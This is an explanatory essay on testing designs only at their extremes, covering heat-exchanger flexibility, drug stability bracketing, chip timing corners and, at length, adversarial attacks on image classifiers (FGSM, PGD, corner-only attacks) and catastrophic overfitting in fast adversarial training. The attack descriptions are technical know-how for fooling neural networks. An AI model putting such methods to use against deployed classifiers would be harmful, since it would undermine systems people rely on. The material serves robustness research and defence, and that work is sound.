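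In 1985, Swaney and Grossmann established conditions under which the worst case for a plant with adjustable settings must be at a corner. Colberg says that these include the case where all the requirements are linear. To see why, suppose setting z₁ works at condition u₁ and setting z₂ works at u₂. If each f is linear, or just convex, in z and u together, then the setting halfway between z₁ and z₂ works at the condition halfway between u₁ and u₂. The same is true of any other weighted average, so a plant that can work at all the corners can work everywhere between them. The argument doesn't apply to the two-setting heater because it has no halfway setting.

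Passing at both ends also doesn't guarantee passing in the middle when H1's flow rate is uncertain, because the heat balance multiplies the flow rate by temperatures that the operators can adjust. Colberg warns that the set of passing conditions may not be convex when flow rates or heat transfer coefficients are uncertain. If only the supply temperatures are uncertain, the requirements can be linear.

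Colberg gives an example of the linear kind, adapted from Grossmann and Floudas, in which a network has two hot streams and two cold ones. Each supply temperature can be 10 K above or below its expected value, which makes 16 corners. Solving a small optimisation problem at each corner gives the best response there. The network fails at seven of the 16 corners, and at the four worst it misses a requirement by 10 K.

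At all four of these corners, a hot stream that must be cooled to 323 K arrives 10 K colder than expected, and one of the cold streams arrives 10 K warmer. The colder hot stream needs less cooling, but it also has to heat a cold stream to 563 K. This is harder when it arrives at 573 K instead of 583 K, because it is then only 10 K above 563 K instead of 20 K.

### How much variation can a plant take?

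Swaney and Grossmann's *flexibility index* measures how far a design is from passing, which the pass-or-fail test doesn't show. It is the largest factor by which engineers can scale the box of expected conditions around its expected point while the plant still passes everywhere inside. An index of 1 or more means the plant passes the original test. The network with 16 corners has an index of 0.5, so it can tolerate supply temperatures that vary by 5 K either way but not by 10 K. The index depends on which point engineers treat as the expected one.

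In 1985, Saboo and colleagues proposed a *resilience index* that takes less work to calculate. It limits the total deviation across all parameters instead of limiting each parameter separately. The resulting shape has two corners per parameter, each with that parameter at its limit and the others at their expected values. Ten parameters therefore give 20 corners instead of 1,024.

This saving narrows the guarantee, which doesn't cover the case where all the parameters are far from their expected values at once. A box would include that case. Checking the corners is also valid only if the set of passing conditions is convex, so Colberg restricts the calculation to uncertain temperatures.

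### Searching away from the corners

Grossmann and Floudas's *active constraint strategy*, published in 1987, can find a worst case anywhere in the uncertainty set. A requirement is *active* if it limits the plant when the operators have chosen the best setting. With one setting to adjust, two requirements are typically active, because moving the setting either way would improve one and worsen the other. In the network with 16 corners, exactly two requirements are active at every corner.

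For each group of requirements that could be active together, the method searches for the condition at which their shared value is highest. The highest value across all groups gives the worst case. The number of groups depends on the number of requirements and settings, not on the number of corners, and the search can end at a point between the corners.

In the first network, the operators can adjust how much H2 preheats C2. Less preheating makes C2 colder, so it cools H1 further, but the gap between them shrinks. The two requirements in conflict are that H1 leave at 323 K or below and that the gap be at least 10 K. The best compromise misses both by the same amount, and this amount is g:

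| w (kW/K) | g (K) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | pass |
| 1.39 | 12.7 | fail |
| 1.85 | −0.2 | pass |

The peak is at about 1.39 kW/K, slightly above the flow rate in Grossmann and Morari's example, because g now combines two kinds of violation. If the engineers require the 10 K gap and look only at H1's outlet temperature, the worst flow rate is about 1.55 kW/K, where H1 leaves at 384 K. The worst flow rate depends on how they measure the failure, but it is well inside the range under each of these measures.

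When requirements are nonlinear, the search within a group can be difficult and can miss the true worst case, as an inexact search can in the cutting-set method.

### The strongest and weakest dose

Drug makers also test at extremes, in cases that official rules permit. A company has to show how long a medicine keeps in every strength and pack size it sells, and the tests can take three years. Guideline Q1D of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, allows a shortcut called *bracketing*, in which companies test only the extremes of factors such as strength and container size. The European Medicines Agency issued the guideline in Europe as *Bracketing and Matrixing Designs for Stability Testing of Drug Substances* (2002).

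Its example is a product in three strengths (50, 75 and 100 mg) and three container sizes (15, 100 and 500 ml), with three batches of each strength. A full study would test all 27 combinations. The bracketing design tests 12, using only the 50 and 100 mg strengths in the 15 and 500 ml containers, so the 75 mg strength and the 100 ml container are never tested.

The guideline states an assumption that extreme-case tests often leave unstated, which is that the stability of the intermediate products "is represented by the stability of the extremes tested". Bracketing is not appropriate unless the company can demonstrate that the chosen strengths and containers are the extremes. Capsules filled with different amounts of the same powder are good candidates for bracketing, but companies generally shouldn't use it if the strengths contain different inactive ingredients.

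When both the container size and the amount inside it vary, the guideline warns against assuming that the largest and smallest containers are the extremes. Suppose that moisture spoils a tablet and enters through the walls of the bottle. What matters is then the wall area per tablet. If we treat the bottles as cubes and choose some plausible contents, we get:

| Bottle | Wall area (cm²) | Tablets | Wall area per tablet (cm²) |
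|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ml | 36 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 100 ml | 129 | 60 | 2.2 |
| 500 ml | 378 | 500 | 0.8 |

The middle bottle lets in the most moisture per tablet, so tests on the smallest and largest would miss the worst case. Under the guideline, companies should compare the characteristics that could affect stability, including wall thickness, the ratio of surface area to volume and how fast water vapour gets in per dose. Here, this comparison would show that the 100 ml bottle is itself an extreme and has to be tested.

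If the tested extremes differ, a company can't claim a longer shelf life for the intermediate products than for the less stable extreme. If the 50 mg strength lasts 36 months and the 100 mg strength 24, the company can claim at most 24 months for the 75 mg strength, not the average of 30. But this rule protects patients only if the middle strength is at least as stable as the less stable extreme, which is the assumption of quasiconvexity again. If the 75 mg strength lasted only 18 months, the bracketing study would not detect it.

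Companies that doubt the assumption can test everything, or they can use *matrixing*, which spreads fewer tests over the different products and dates. In one of the guideline's matrixing designs, companies test every combination of strength, container and batch, but not on every date. This relies on a different assumption about in-between points, that the product changes linearly over time. The guideline requires companies to test all the selected combinations at the start and the end, and to include at least three test dates in the first year. It does not allow matrixing if earlier data show large variability.

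ICH has since replaced Q1D with a single guideline on stability testing, Q1. The draft, which the US FDA published as *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), keeps the premise of bracketing, the need to demonstrate the extremes, and the limit on the shelf life of intermediate products. It adds coatings and stopper material to the characteristics to compare, and says that containers that let some vapour through may need special justification. According to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026), ICH published the final version, with several modifications, on 26 November 2026, and regulators can now put it into effect.

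### Slow, fast, hot and cold chips

Chip designers check their circuits at *process, voltage and temperature corners*. "Process" refers to small differences in manufacturing that make transistors faster or slower than intended. Most digital chips use two types of transistor, and each type can be slow or fast, which gives four combinations. Combining these with the high and low limits for voltage and temperature makes 16 corners. The main requirement is that signals arrive on time, so the requirement function is typically a signal's delay minus the time available.

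Designers used to expect the longest delays with slow transistors, low voltage and high temperature. This is correct if delay is monotone in each quantity, but temperature has two opposing effects on a transistor. Heat makes it harder for charge to move through the material, which slows the transistor, but it also lowers the voltage at which the transistor switches on, which speeds it up. The slowing effect is stronger at high supply voltages, but the speeding effect can be stronger at low ones, so that a chip is slowest in the cold. Engineers call this reversal *temperature inversion*.

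In a simplified model of the change, the delay is proportional to T^1.5/D², where T is the temperature in kelvins and D is the amount by which the supply voltage exceeds the switching voltage. In this model, D rises by 1 millivolt per kelvin as the switching voltage falls. The table compares the delay at each temperature with the delay at 27°C.

| D at 27°C | −40°C | 27°C | 125°C | Slowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
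| 0.8 V | 0.82 | 1 | 1.21 | hot end |
| 0.4 V | 0.988 | 1 | 0.986 | middle |
| 0.2 V | 1.55 | 1 | 0.69 | cold end |

With D at 0.8 or 0.2 volts, checking both temperature limits finds the longest delay, but checking only the hot limit would give a badly wrong answer at 0.2 volts. At 0.4 volts, the two effects balance at 27°C, and the longest delay occurs between the limits. It is only a little over 1 per cent longer than the delays at the limits, so the problem is much milder than in the heat exchanger network, but it matters for a signal with almost no time to spare.

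Chip design has no single public rule like the drug guideline. The chip's manufacturer usually supplies transistor models for each corner and recommends which combinations to check. Designers who know that the temperature effect can reverse can add the cold corner at low voltage to their list. If the delay may peak between the limits, they need to simulate intermediate temperatures as well or leave a timing margin large enough to cover the peak, because adding more corners won't help. In the example at 0.4 volts, a margin of 2 per cent at both temperature limits would be enough.

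## Why do neural networks fall outside the conditions?

A chip designer can explain why a delay might peak at a moderate temperature, but nobody has a similar explanation for an image classifier. The shape of the classifier's requirement function depends on millions of learned weights, and ordinary training does nothing to make that function convex, quasiconvex, multi-affine or monotone.

### Flat pieces joined at creases

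A *ReLU (rectified linear unit) network* consists of layers of units, with each layer feeding the next. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function relu(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The final layer only takes weighted sums.

The graph of relu is two straight lines that meet at a crease. Adding such functions together, or feeding one into another, makes more creases but no curves. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the resulting function as continuous and piecewise linear. The creases divide the space of inputs into finitely many pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. With two inputs, the graph looks like a sheet of paper with straight folds.

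Two units are enough to defeat a corner check. Let

f(x) = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1, and suppose that f must not exceed 0.25.

| x | relu(x) | 2 relu(x − 0.5) | f(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | pass, just |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | fail |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | pass, just |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | pass |

The network passes comfortably at both ends of the range but fails everywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half the range. Its output rises and then falls, so it is neither monotone nor quasiconvex.

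The weight of −2 makes the network non-convex. Each unit is a convex function, and adding convex functions with positive weights preserves convexity, but subtracting one can break it. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network with one hidden layer is convex exactly when none of its output weights is negative, excluding a few degenerate cases such as relu(x) − relu(−x), which is just x. Ordinary training allows these weights to take either sign.

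Designers can build convexity into a network. In an *input-convex neural network*, the weights applied to hidden units' outputs are never negative, which makes the network's output a convex function of its input, however many layers it has. This suits a single output that must stay below a limit, but requiring convexity for both classes of a two-class classifier would make the classifier linear. The images labelled A would have to form a convex set, and so would the images labelled B, and two convex sets that together fill the input space can only meet along a flat boundary.

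Monotonicity is not a natural assumption for images either. A bright pixel in the centre of a digit is evidence for an 8 and against a 0, but the same pixel may have the opposite effect when its neighbours change.

A trained network could still have one of these properties by chance, but this is hard to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, so no fast algorithm can do it for every network unless P = NP. Convexity is easy to check in networks with one hidden layer, because the signs of the output weights determine it. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, checking convexity in networks with three or more layers becomes intractable as the number of inputs grows.

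### Where the worst case can be

The creases cut a perturbation box into polytopes. On each polytope, every class score is linear, so g, the highest wrong score minus the right one, is a maximum of linear functions. That makes g convex there, so a corner check is valid on that polytope. The worst case over the whole box is therefore at a corner of one of the polytopes.

Some of these corners are also corners of the box. Others are points where creases cross one another or meet the sides of the box, and may be deep inside it. In the two-unit example, the pieces run from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, so testing 0, 0.5 and 1 gives the exact answer.

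A network with a second input y can compute f(x) + f(y) using four units. On the square where x and y both run from 0 to 1, the output is 0 at all four corners, at most 0.5 on the edges, and 1 at the centre. If the limit is 0.75, every point on the edges passes, including the corners, but the network fails in a diamond around the centre that covers an eighth of the square. The creases at x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 divide the square into four smaller ones. These have nine distinct corners, including the centre, so checking all nine finds the failure.

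Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Hyperlyve* to certify control systems. They train a ReLU network to serve as a Lyapunov function, which must be positive everywhere except at the resting point. They prove that if the network fails to be positive at any point in a piece, it also fails at a corner of that piece, so testing finitely many corners covers infinitely many states. In one example with two state variables, a network of eight units had 16 pieces, ten of which contained violations.

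Checking the corners of the pieces isn't enough to show that the function also keeps falling as the system moves, because the rate of fall depends on the system's physics as well as on the network, and the physics can be nonlinear. Yarbrough and colleagues therefore check this condition with a branch-and-bound search inside each piece.

### Too many pieces to list

At any given input, each unit is either on or off. A network with N units therefore has up to 2^N on-off patterns, each with its own linear function. The eight units in the Lyapunov example allow 256 patterns, but only 16 pieces appeared. More pieces are possible with more inputs. With at least 100 inputs, a single layer of 100 units can produce all 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30.

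Even counting the pieces is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting them exactly is #P-hard for networks with just one hidden layer, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has more than one piece. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives exact counts for networks that recognise handwritten digits, but each network had only 22 hidden units.

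These results concern the hardest networks, and typical networks may have far fewer pieces than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average number of pieces along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Its experiments suggest that the total stays far below the exponential maximum after training too.

An exact check is practical along a line. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) give an algorithm that finds every piece a line passes through, often within seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. They applied it to three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A line from an all-black image to a photograph crossed about 2,600 pieces on average in the smallest network and 14,000 in the largest.

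They also examined a network that advises aircraft how to avoid a collision. Along one line of approach, it advised a weak left turn almost throughout, but a strong one for a stretch in the middle. Evenly spaced samples along the line had missed that stretch. The exact method could not miss it, but it covers only one line at a time, and the box around a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions. Methods that prove something about the whole box usually calculate bounds instead of checking every piece.

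### Why attacks aim at corners

An *attack* searches the perturbation box for an image that the classifier gets wrong. One of the best-known attacks tests only one corner of the box, because it uses the same formula that gave the worst load for the lorry.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this attack as the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM. Let L(x) be the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Let sᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i at the original image. If each value changes by a small amount dᵢ, then

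L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + s₁d₁ + … + sₙdₙ

The right-hand side is linear in the changes, and each change can be anything from −ε to ε, where ε is epsilon. The largest possible increase is therefore

ε(|s₁| + … + |sₙ|)

and the attack reaches it by setting each dᵢ to ε if sᵢ is positive and to −ε if sᵢ is negative. For slopes of 2, −0.5 and 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, the changes are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and the loss rises by 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.26. The list of all the slopes is the *gradient*, which a computer can calculate in one pass back through the network. One such pass picks out the worst of the 2^3072 corners, provided that the linear approximation is right.

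The sum also explains why changes too small to notice can do so much damage. If the slopes have an average size of 0.1 and ε is 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, each pixel value contributes about 0.003, which adds up to 9.6 over 3,072 values. If each value moved up or down by ε at random instead, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical change would be about 0.17.

For a linear classifier, the FGSM step finds the true worst case in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one by logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 per cent of the images. With an ε of 0.25, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, FGSM raised the error rate to 99 per cent. No perturbation in the box could therefore make the classifier fail on the remaining 1 per cent.

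For a network with creases, the prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose an attack targets f in the earlier two-unit network, which has a limit of 0.25. The attack starts at x = 0.2 with an ε of 0.6, so the box runs from −0.4 to 0.8. The slope at 0.2 is 1, so the linear approximation predicts that f will reach 0.8 at the upper end of the box. But the slope changes sign at 0.5, and f is only 0.2 at the upper end. The network passes at the original input and at both ends of the box but fails at x = 0.5.

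*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) also criticizes FGSM for not exploring the box well enough, because its step has a fixed size. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes many small steps. It recalculates the gradient after each one and moves any value that has left the box back to the nearest limit, so it can stop anywhere in the box. With steps of 0.1 in the example, PGD would find a failure straight away, at x = 0.3.

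### Where a freer search ends up

Since PGD can stop anywhere, its stopping points are evidence about where failures are. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran it until it converged and found that it mostly ended at corners. They published the distribution of stopping points for one network, a wide ResNet trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images to make it robust, at an ε of 8/255. They report similar results for ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, but give no distribution and don't say which network they used.

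They then built an attack that searches only corners. It uses the network's loss on each image it submits, but not the gradient. The attack divides the picture into blocks, sets each block to plus or minus ε, and keeps changing signs as long as the loss rises. It then splits the blocks into smaller ones and repeats. The table compares its success rate with that of PGD, which had access to the gradient.

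| Network | ε | Corner-only attack (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, trained to be robust | 8/255 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.01 | 81.3 | 99.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack did no worse than 20 steps of PGD even though it tested only corners. The gap in the last row is large, but the corner-only attack could submit at most 10,000 images per photograph and may have reached that limit before it found a corner that failed. The gap therefore doesn't show that the failures the attack missed were between corners.

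Other researchers also found that attacks often succeed at corners. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, observed that successful perturbations usually change every value by the full ε, except where that would make a pixel brighter than white or darker than black. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, found that an attack doesn't need the exact corner. On networks for three image datasets, getting the signs right for the 30 per cent of values with the steepest slopes was enough to cause mistakes on about 70 per cent of the images, so a network that fails at one corner tends to fail at many.

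PGD tends to reach corners partly because, like FGSM, it uses only the sign of each slope. Every value therefore moves by the same amount in each step, and a value whose slope keeps its sign soon reaches the limit. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared PGD with their own attack, which also uses the size of each slope. Both attacks ran for seven steps against a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

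| Attack | Values at the limit after 7 steps (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9 | 43.19 |
| Yang and colleagues' attack | 70.6 | 42.88 |

The attack that pushed fewer values to their limits was slightly stronger. On average, it left about 900 of an image's 3,072 values short of a limit, which technically makes the image an in-between point. This doesn't contradict Moon and colleagues, because seven steps is well short of convergence and the share of values at a limit was still rising for both attacks. But it shows that an attack can match PGD without going to the corners.

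### How linear is a network inside the box?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If a network were exactly linear inside the perturbation box, the FGSM corner would be the worst case, and passing the test there would prove robustness throughout the box.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested whether networks are strictly linear between an image and its FGSM counterpart by following the line from one to the other. The line crossed many of the network's linear pieces, whereas strict linearity would have kept it within one. On ordinary networks for handwritten digits, it typically crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. They also checked whether neighbouring pieces had nearly the same slope, and found that the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 per cent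 on average.

FGSM still works well on such networks, perhaps partly because the worst case can be at a corner even when the loss isn't linear. If each slope keeps its sign throughout the box, the loss is monotone in each input, and the FGSM corner is the exact worst case however much the slopes change in size. If only a few slopes change sign, that corner may not be the worst point, but its loss is still likely to be high.

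Training also affects how close a network is to linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along a line than ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 network on which Moon and colleagues saw PGD end at corners was robustly trained, so it was probably closer to linear than most. Moon and colleagues' result supports searching the corners first in a network that is nearly linear at the scale of ε. But it only describes where attacks succeed, so it doesn't guarantee that a network that passes at the corners is robust between them.

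### One corner, many corners or all of them

Developers who say that a classifier withstands the largest allowed perturbations could mean any of three tests.

| Test | Corners tested per colour image of 32 × 32 pixels | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| One corner, as in FGSM | 1 | The network is right at the corner that the linear approximation picks |
| Many corners, as in a corner-only attack | up to thousands | The search found no corner where the network is wrong |
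| All corners | 2^3072 | The network is right at every corner |

Testing one corner is weak evidence of robustness if the gradient at the original image is misleading, and training can make it misleading. A network trained only on FGSM images may learn to classify that one corner correctly while it fails elsewhere in the box, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

Testing many corners helps, but choosing the right ones matters more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, so it trained on random corners. It still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM images, compared with 17.9 per cent for a similar network trained on FGSM images.

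A guided search does much better than a random one. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly flip the signs of all the values at once, then of each half, each quarter and so on, and keep each flip that raises the loss. This takes at most about 8,200 trials for a CIFAR-10 image. They prove that the result is at least as damaging as FGSM's if small test steps measure the slopes accurately, but they don't prove that it is the worst corner.

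A network that is right at every corner could still fail inside the box, as the four-unit network does. The exception is a box that no crease crosses, where every unit stays either on or off throughout. The scores are then linear in the box, so the worst case for each wrong class is at a corner, which the sum formula identifies. For a ten-class classifier, nine of these calculations are enough to prove that it is right throughout the box or to find an image it gets wrong.

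## What happens when a network is trained only on the largest perturbations?

Researchers have used the FGSM attack to train networks as well as to test them. Networks trained this way often classify both an image and its FGSM corner correctly but misclassify points between the two. Several teams have measured these failures in detail, so they are some of the best evidence of what testing only at extremes can miss.

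### Training on one corner per image

In *adversarial training*, a network learns from attacked images instead of the originals. The developer takes a batch of images, uses an attack to look for the most damaging perturbation of each one, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. The ideal would be to choose the weights that minimise

the average, over all images, of the largest loss in each image's perturbation box

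The attack estimates that largest loss. PGD gives a good estimate but is slow, because each step needs another pass through the network. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that training on CIFAR-10 took 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,996 seconds with FGSM.

FGSM training is the simplest form of *one-step training*. On each pass through the training images, the network trains on each image's current FGSM corner.

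A popular variant starts at a random point in the box, takes a step of 1.25 × epsilon, and moves any value outside the box back to the limit. About 62 per cent of the values end at a limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, give a formula for the typical size of the change, which is about 7/255 when epsilon is 8/255. These training points are technically between the corners of the box, but close to one of them.

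### A sudden collapse

One-step training works well at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM to train a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255. Around the 23rd *epoch*, or pass through the training images, its accuracy on test images changed abruptly:

| Attack | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 43.5 | 86.7 |
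| PGD | 40.1 | 0.0 |

Wong, Rice and Kolter described this problem in 2020 and called it *catastrophic overfitting*. The network does well against its training attack, even on new images, where an ordinary overfitted network would do badly, but it does badly against other attacks. A developer who measured only FGSM accuracy would therefore think that robustness had doubled.

Whether the collapse occurs depends on the size of epsilon. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 worked up to 6/255 and the random-start variant up to 9/255. On ImageNet, they saw no collapse with FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255.

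### Between the image and the corner

A fall in PGD accuracy shows that there are failures somewhere in the box, but not where they are. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked for them on the straight line from each image to its FGSM corner. They tested 100 points on each line and calculated the network's *distortion*:

distortion = (images classified correctly at both ends but wrongly somewhere between) / (images classified correctly at both ends)

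If a network is right at both ends for 80 images but wrong somewhere in between for 60 of them, its distortion is 75 per cent, the share of passes at both ends that are misleading. The true share may be higher, since testing 100 points can miss a narrow failure.

Kim and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with an epsilon of 8/255. Under one-step training with a random start, distortion appeared in the 22nd epoch, just as accuracy under seven-step PGD fell sharply. Around the 45th epoch, the distortion disappeared and PGD accuracy recovered. Soon after the 70th epoch, the network collapsed again, with high distortion, and never recovered.

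They also recorded the 71st epoch batch by batch. PGD accuracy began to fall after about 240 batches. As it fell, the average size of PGD's perturbations shrank, which suggests the attack was succeeding before it reached the limits of the box. The squared size of the gradient rose to roughly 35 times its earlier level.

Networks that Kim and colleagues trained with multi-step attacks had zero distortion throughout, even when the attack was PGD with only two steps. These networks reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy under seven-step PGD on the training images, but the two-step network had only 36 per cent accuracy on test images under a stronger, 50-step attack. A network can therefore have zero distortion, meaning that the tests at the two ends are not misleading along that line, without being highly robust.

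Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy at different distances along the same kind of line. Before an FGSM-trained network collapsed, larger perturbations reduced its accuracy more. After the collapse, accuracy was lowest about a fifth of the way to the corner and rose beyond that point. With an epsilon of 8/255, that is a change of less than two brightness levels out of 255.

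Some images are more prone to this than others. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient size, then trained a network with steps large enough to make it collapse. The tenth with the largest gradients was affected first, and its average loss peaked in the middle of the box. The loss was less distorted around the tenth with the smallest gradients.

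### Which failures are really in between?

Each image that the distortion measure counts has a failure strictly between two points that pass. For these images, this rules out the possibility that PGD is only finding failures at corners FGSM never tested, which might otherwise explain its results. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's curve also shows in-between failures. If accuracy is lower a fifth of the way to the corner than at the corner, some images must fail at the nearer point and pass at the corner.

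Neither measurement shows that these images pass at every corner, so a complete corner check, if feasible, might still have found a fault in these networks. But a failure between two passing points does show that the requirement function is not quasiconvex there.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that the dip along the FGSM line opened only after PGD accuracy had reached zero. They followed their network from just before its collapse, with 196 batches to an epoch:

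| Batches | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Perturbations along the FGSM line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | still robust | larger ones do more damage |
| 140 to 392 | falls to zero | all sizes become ineffective |
| 392 to 784 | stays at zero | smaller ones start to do more damage |

In the middle stage, the failures that PGD found were mostly away from the FGSM line. The experiment does not show whether they were at other corners or at in-between points in other directions. Kim and colleagues saw distortion rise as PGD accuracy fell, whereas Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw it rise afterwards. This may be because only Kim and colleagues used a random start.

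A network can also have zero distortion but almost no robustness. Kim and colleagues found this on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs that is harder than CIFAR-10. One network collapsed at the 67th epoch. By the 89th, its distortion had returned to zero, but its PGD accuracy was still close to zero.

Another one-step method collapsed without any dip. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates how far an image is from being misclassified and moves it just past that point. The network's accuracy against PGD attacks fell to zero over about 30 epochs. Larger perturbations still did more damage than smaller ones, but the DeepFool perturbations shrank, so the network was training on points increasingly close to the original images and failing on points farther away.

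### Why failures move away from the tested points

Let t be the fraction of the way from an image to its FGSM corner, and suppose that g = 2t − 1 along this line. The network then fails whenever t is above 0.5. Training on the corner has to lower g at t = 1, and it could do this in at least two ways:

- It could flatten the function, so that g = −1 everywhere on the line.
- It could add a crease, so that g = 2t − 1 − 8 relu(t − 0.75).

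| t | g before training | g after flattening | g after adding a crease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Both changes give the same values at the image and at the corner, so a loss measured only at those points does not favor the flat function. But the creased function fails from t = 0.5 to t = 0.83. One-step training will not repair this, because the slope at the original image still points towards the corner. FGSM therefore picks the corner again, where the network's output is already correct.

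The same thing can happen whenever designers optimise a system against the points they use to test it. Passing at test points chosen independently of the design is at least some evidence about nearby points, but it is much weaker evidence once the designers have adjusted the system until it passes at those points, because the adjustment may have changed little elsewhere.

The cutting-set method guards against this by searching the whole uncertainty set again after every redesign. One-step training replaces that search with FGSM's linear approximation.

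Multi-step training restores the search for failures. On the creased function, PGD with steps of 0.1 would climb from t = 0 to about 0.8, turn back when the slope changed sign, and then alternate between 0.7 and 0.8. The network fails at both points, so the next weight update would lower g there. A failure can persist only where the search doesn't reach it, which can still happen when PGD takes too few steps for a large box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger values of epsilon.

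Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether a network has to train on in-between points to be robust there. They ran ten-step PGD and moved each perturbation to a corner of the box before training on it. They then measured robust accuracy with a 50-step attack that started from ten random points and could stop anywhere in the box.

| Training points | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Corners chosen by FGSM | 0.00 |
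| Points chosen by ten-step PGD | 50.48 |
| Corners chosen by ten-step PGD | 50.64 |

A network trained only on the largest perturbations can be as robust in between as one trained on points throughout the box, as long as a good search chooses the corners. The creased function doesn't capture this because it follows a single line with one corner at the end. In the full box, a search can reach a different corner each time the weights change, and a crease that fixes one corner will not fix all the others. This result comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10, not from a theorem, and the attack could have missed some failures in between.

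### What changes inside the network?

The crease example shows how a network can collapse, but not why it collapses so suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the sudden collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point in its box. This *gradient alignment* is 1 if the network is linear in the box and about 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the epoch when the network collapsed.

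Alignment is high in an untrained network, which helps explain why one-step training works at first. In a network with only four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to one filter that had become an edge detector and greatly amplified pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to one filter in deep networks.

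They then added a penalty for poor alignment, which they called GradAlign. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at an epsilon of 32/255, which is good evidence that non-linearity contributes to the problem. But Kim and colleagues had used GradAlign to train the Tiny ImageNet network that had zero distortion and almost no robustness. After a collapse, restoring alignment did not make the network robust again.

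Andriushchenko and Flammarion also argue that a random start helps only because it makes the perturbations smaller, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested this by enlarging random-start perturbations to the length of FGSM's. With an epsilon of 8/255 and a small enough initial step, training still didn't collapse, so direction matters as well as size. They also tested two other proposed causes and concluded that none of the three fully explained the collapse.

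In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its perturbation, so the perturbation may contain clues to the label, which a network could learn to rely on instead of the picture. This would explain why Kim and colleagues' collapsed network classified 95.1 per cent of FGSM images correctly but only 84.5 per cent of the original images.

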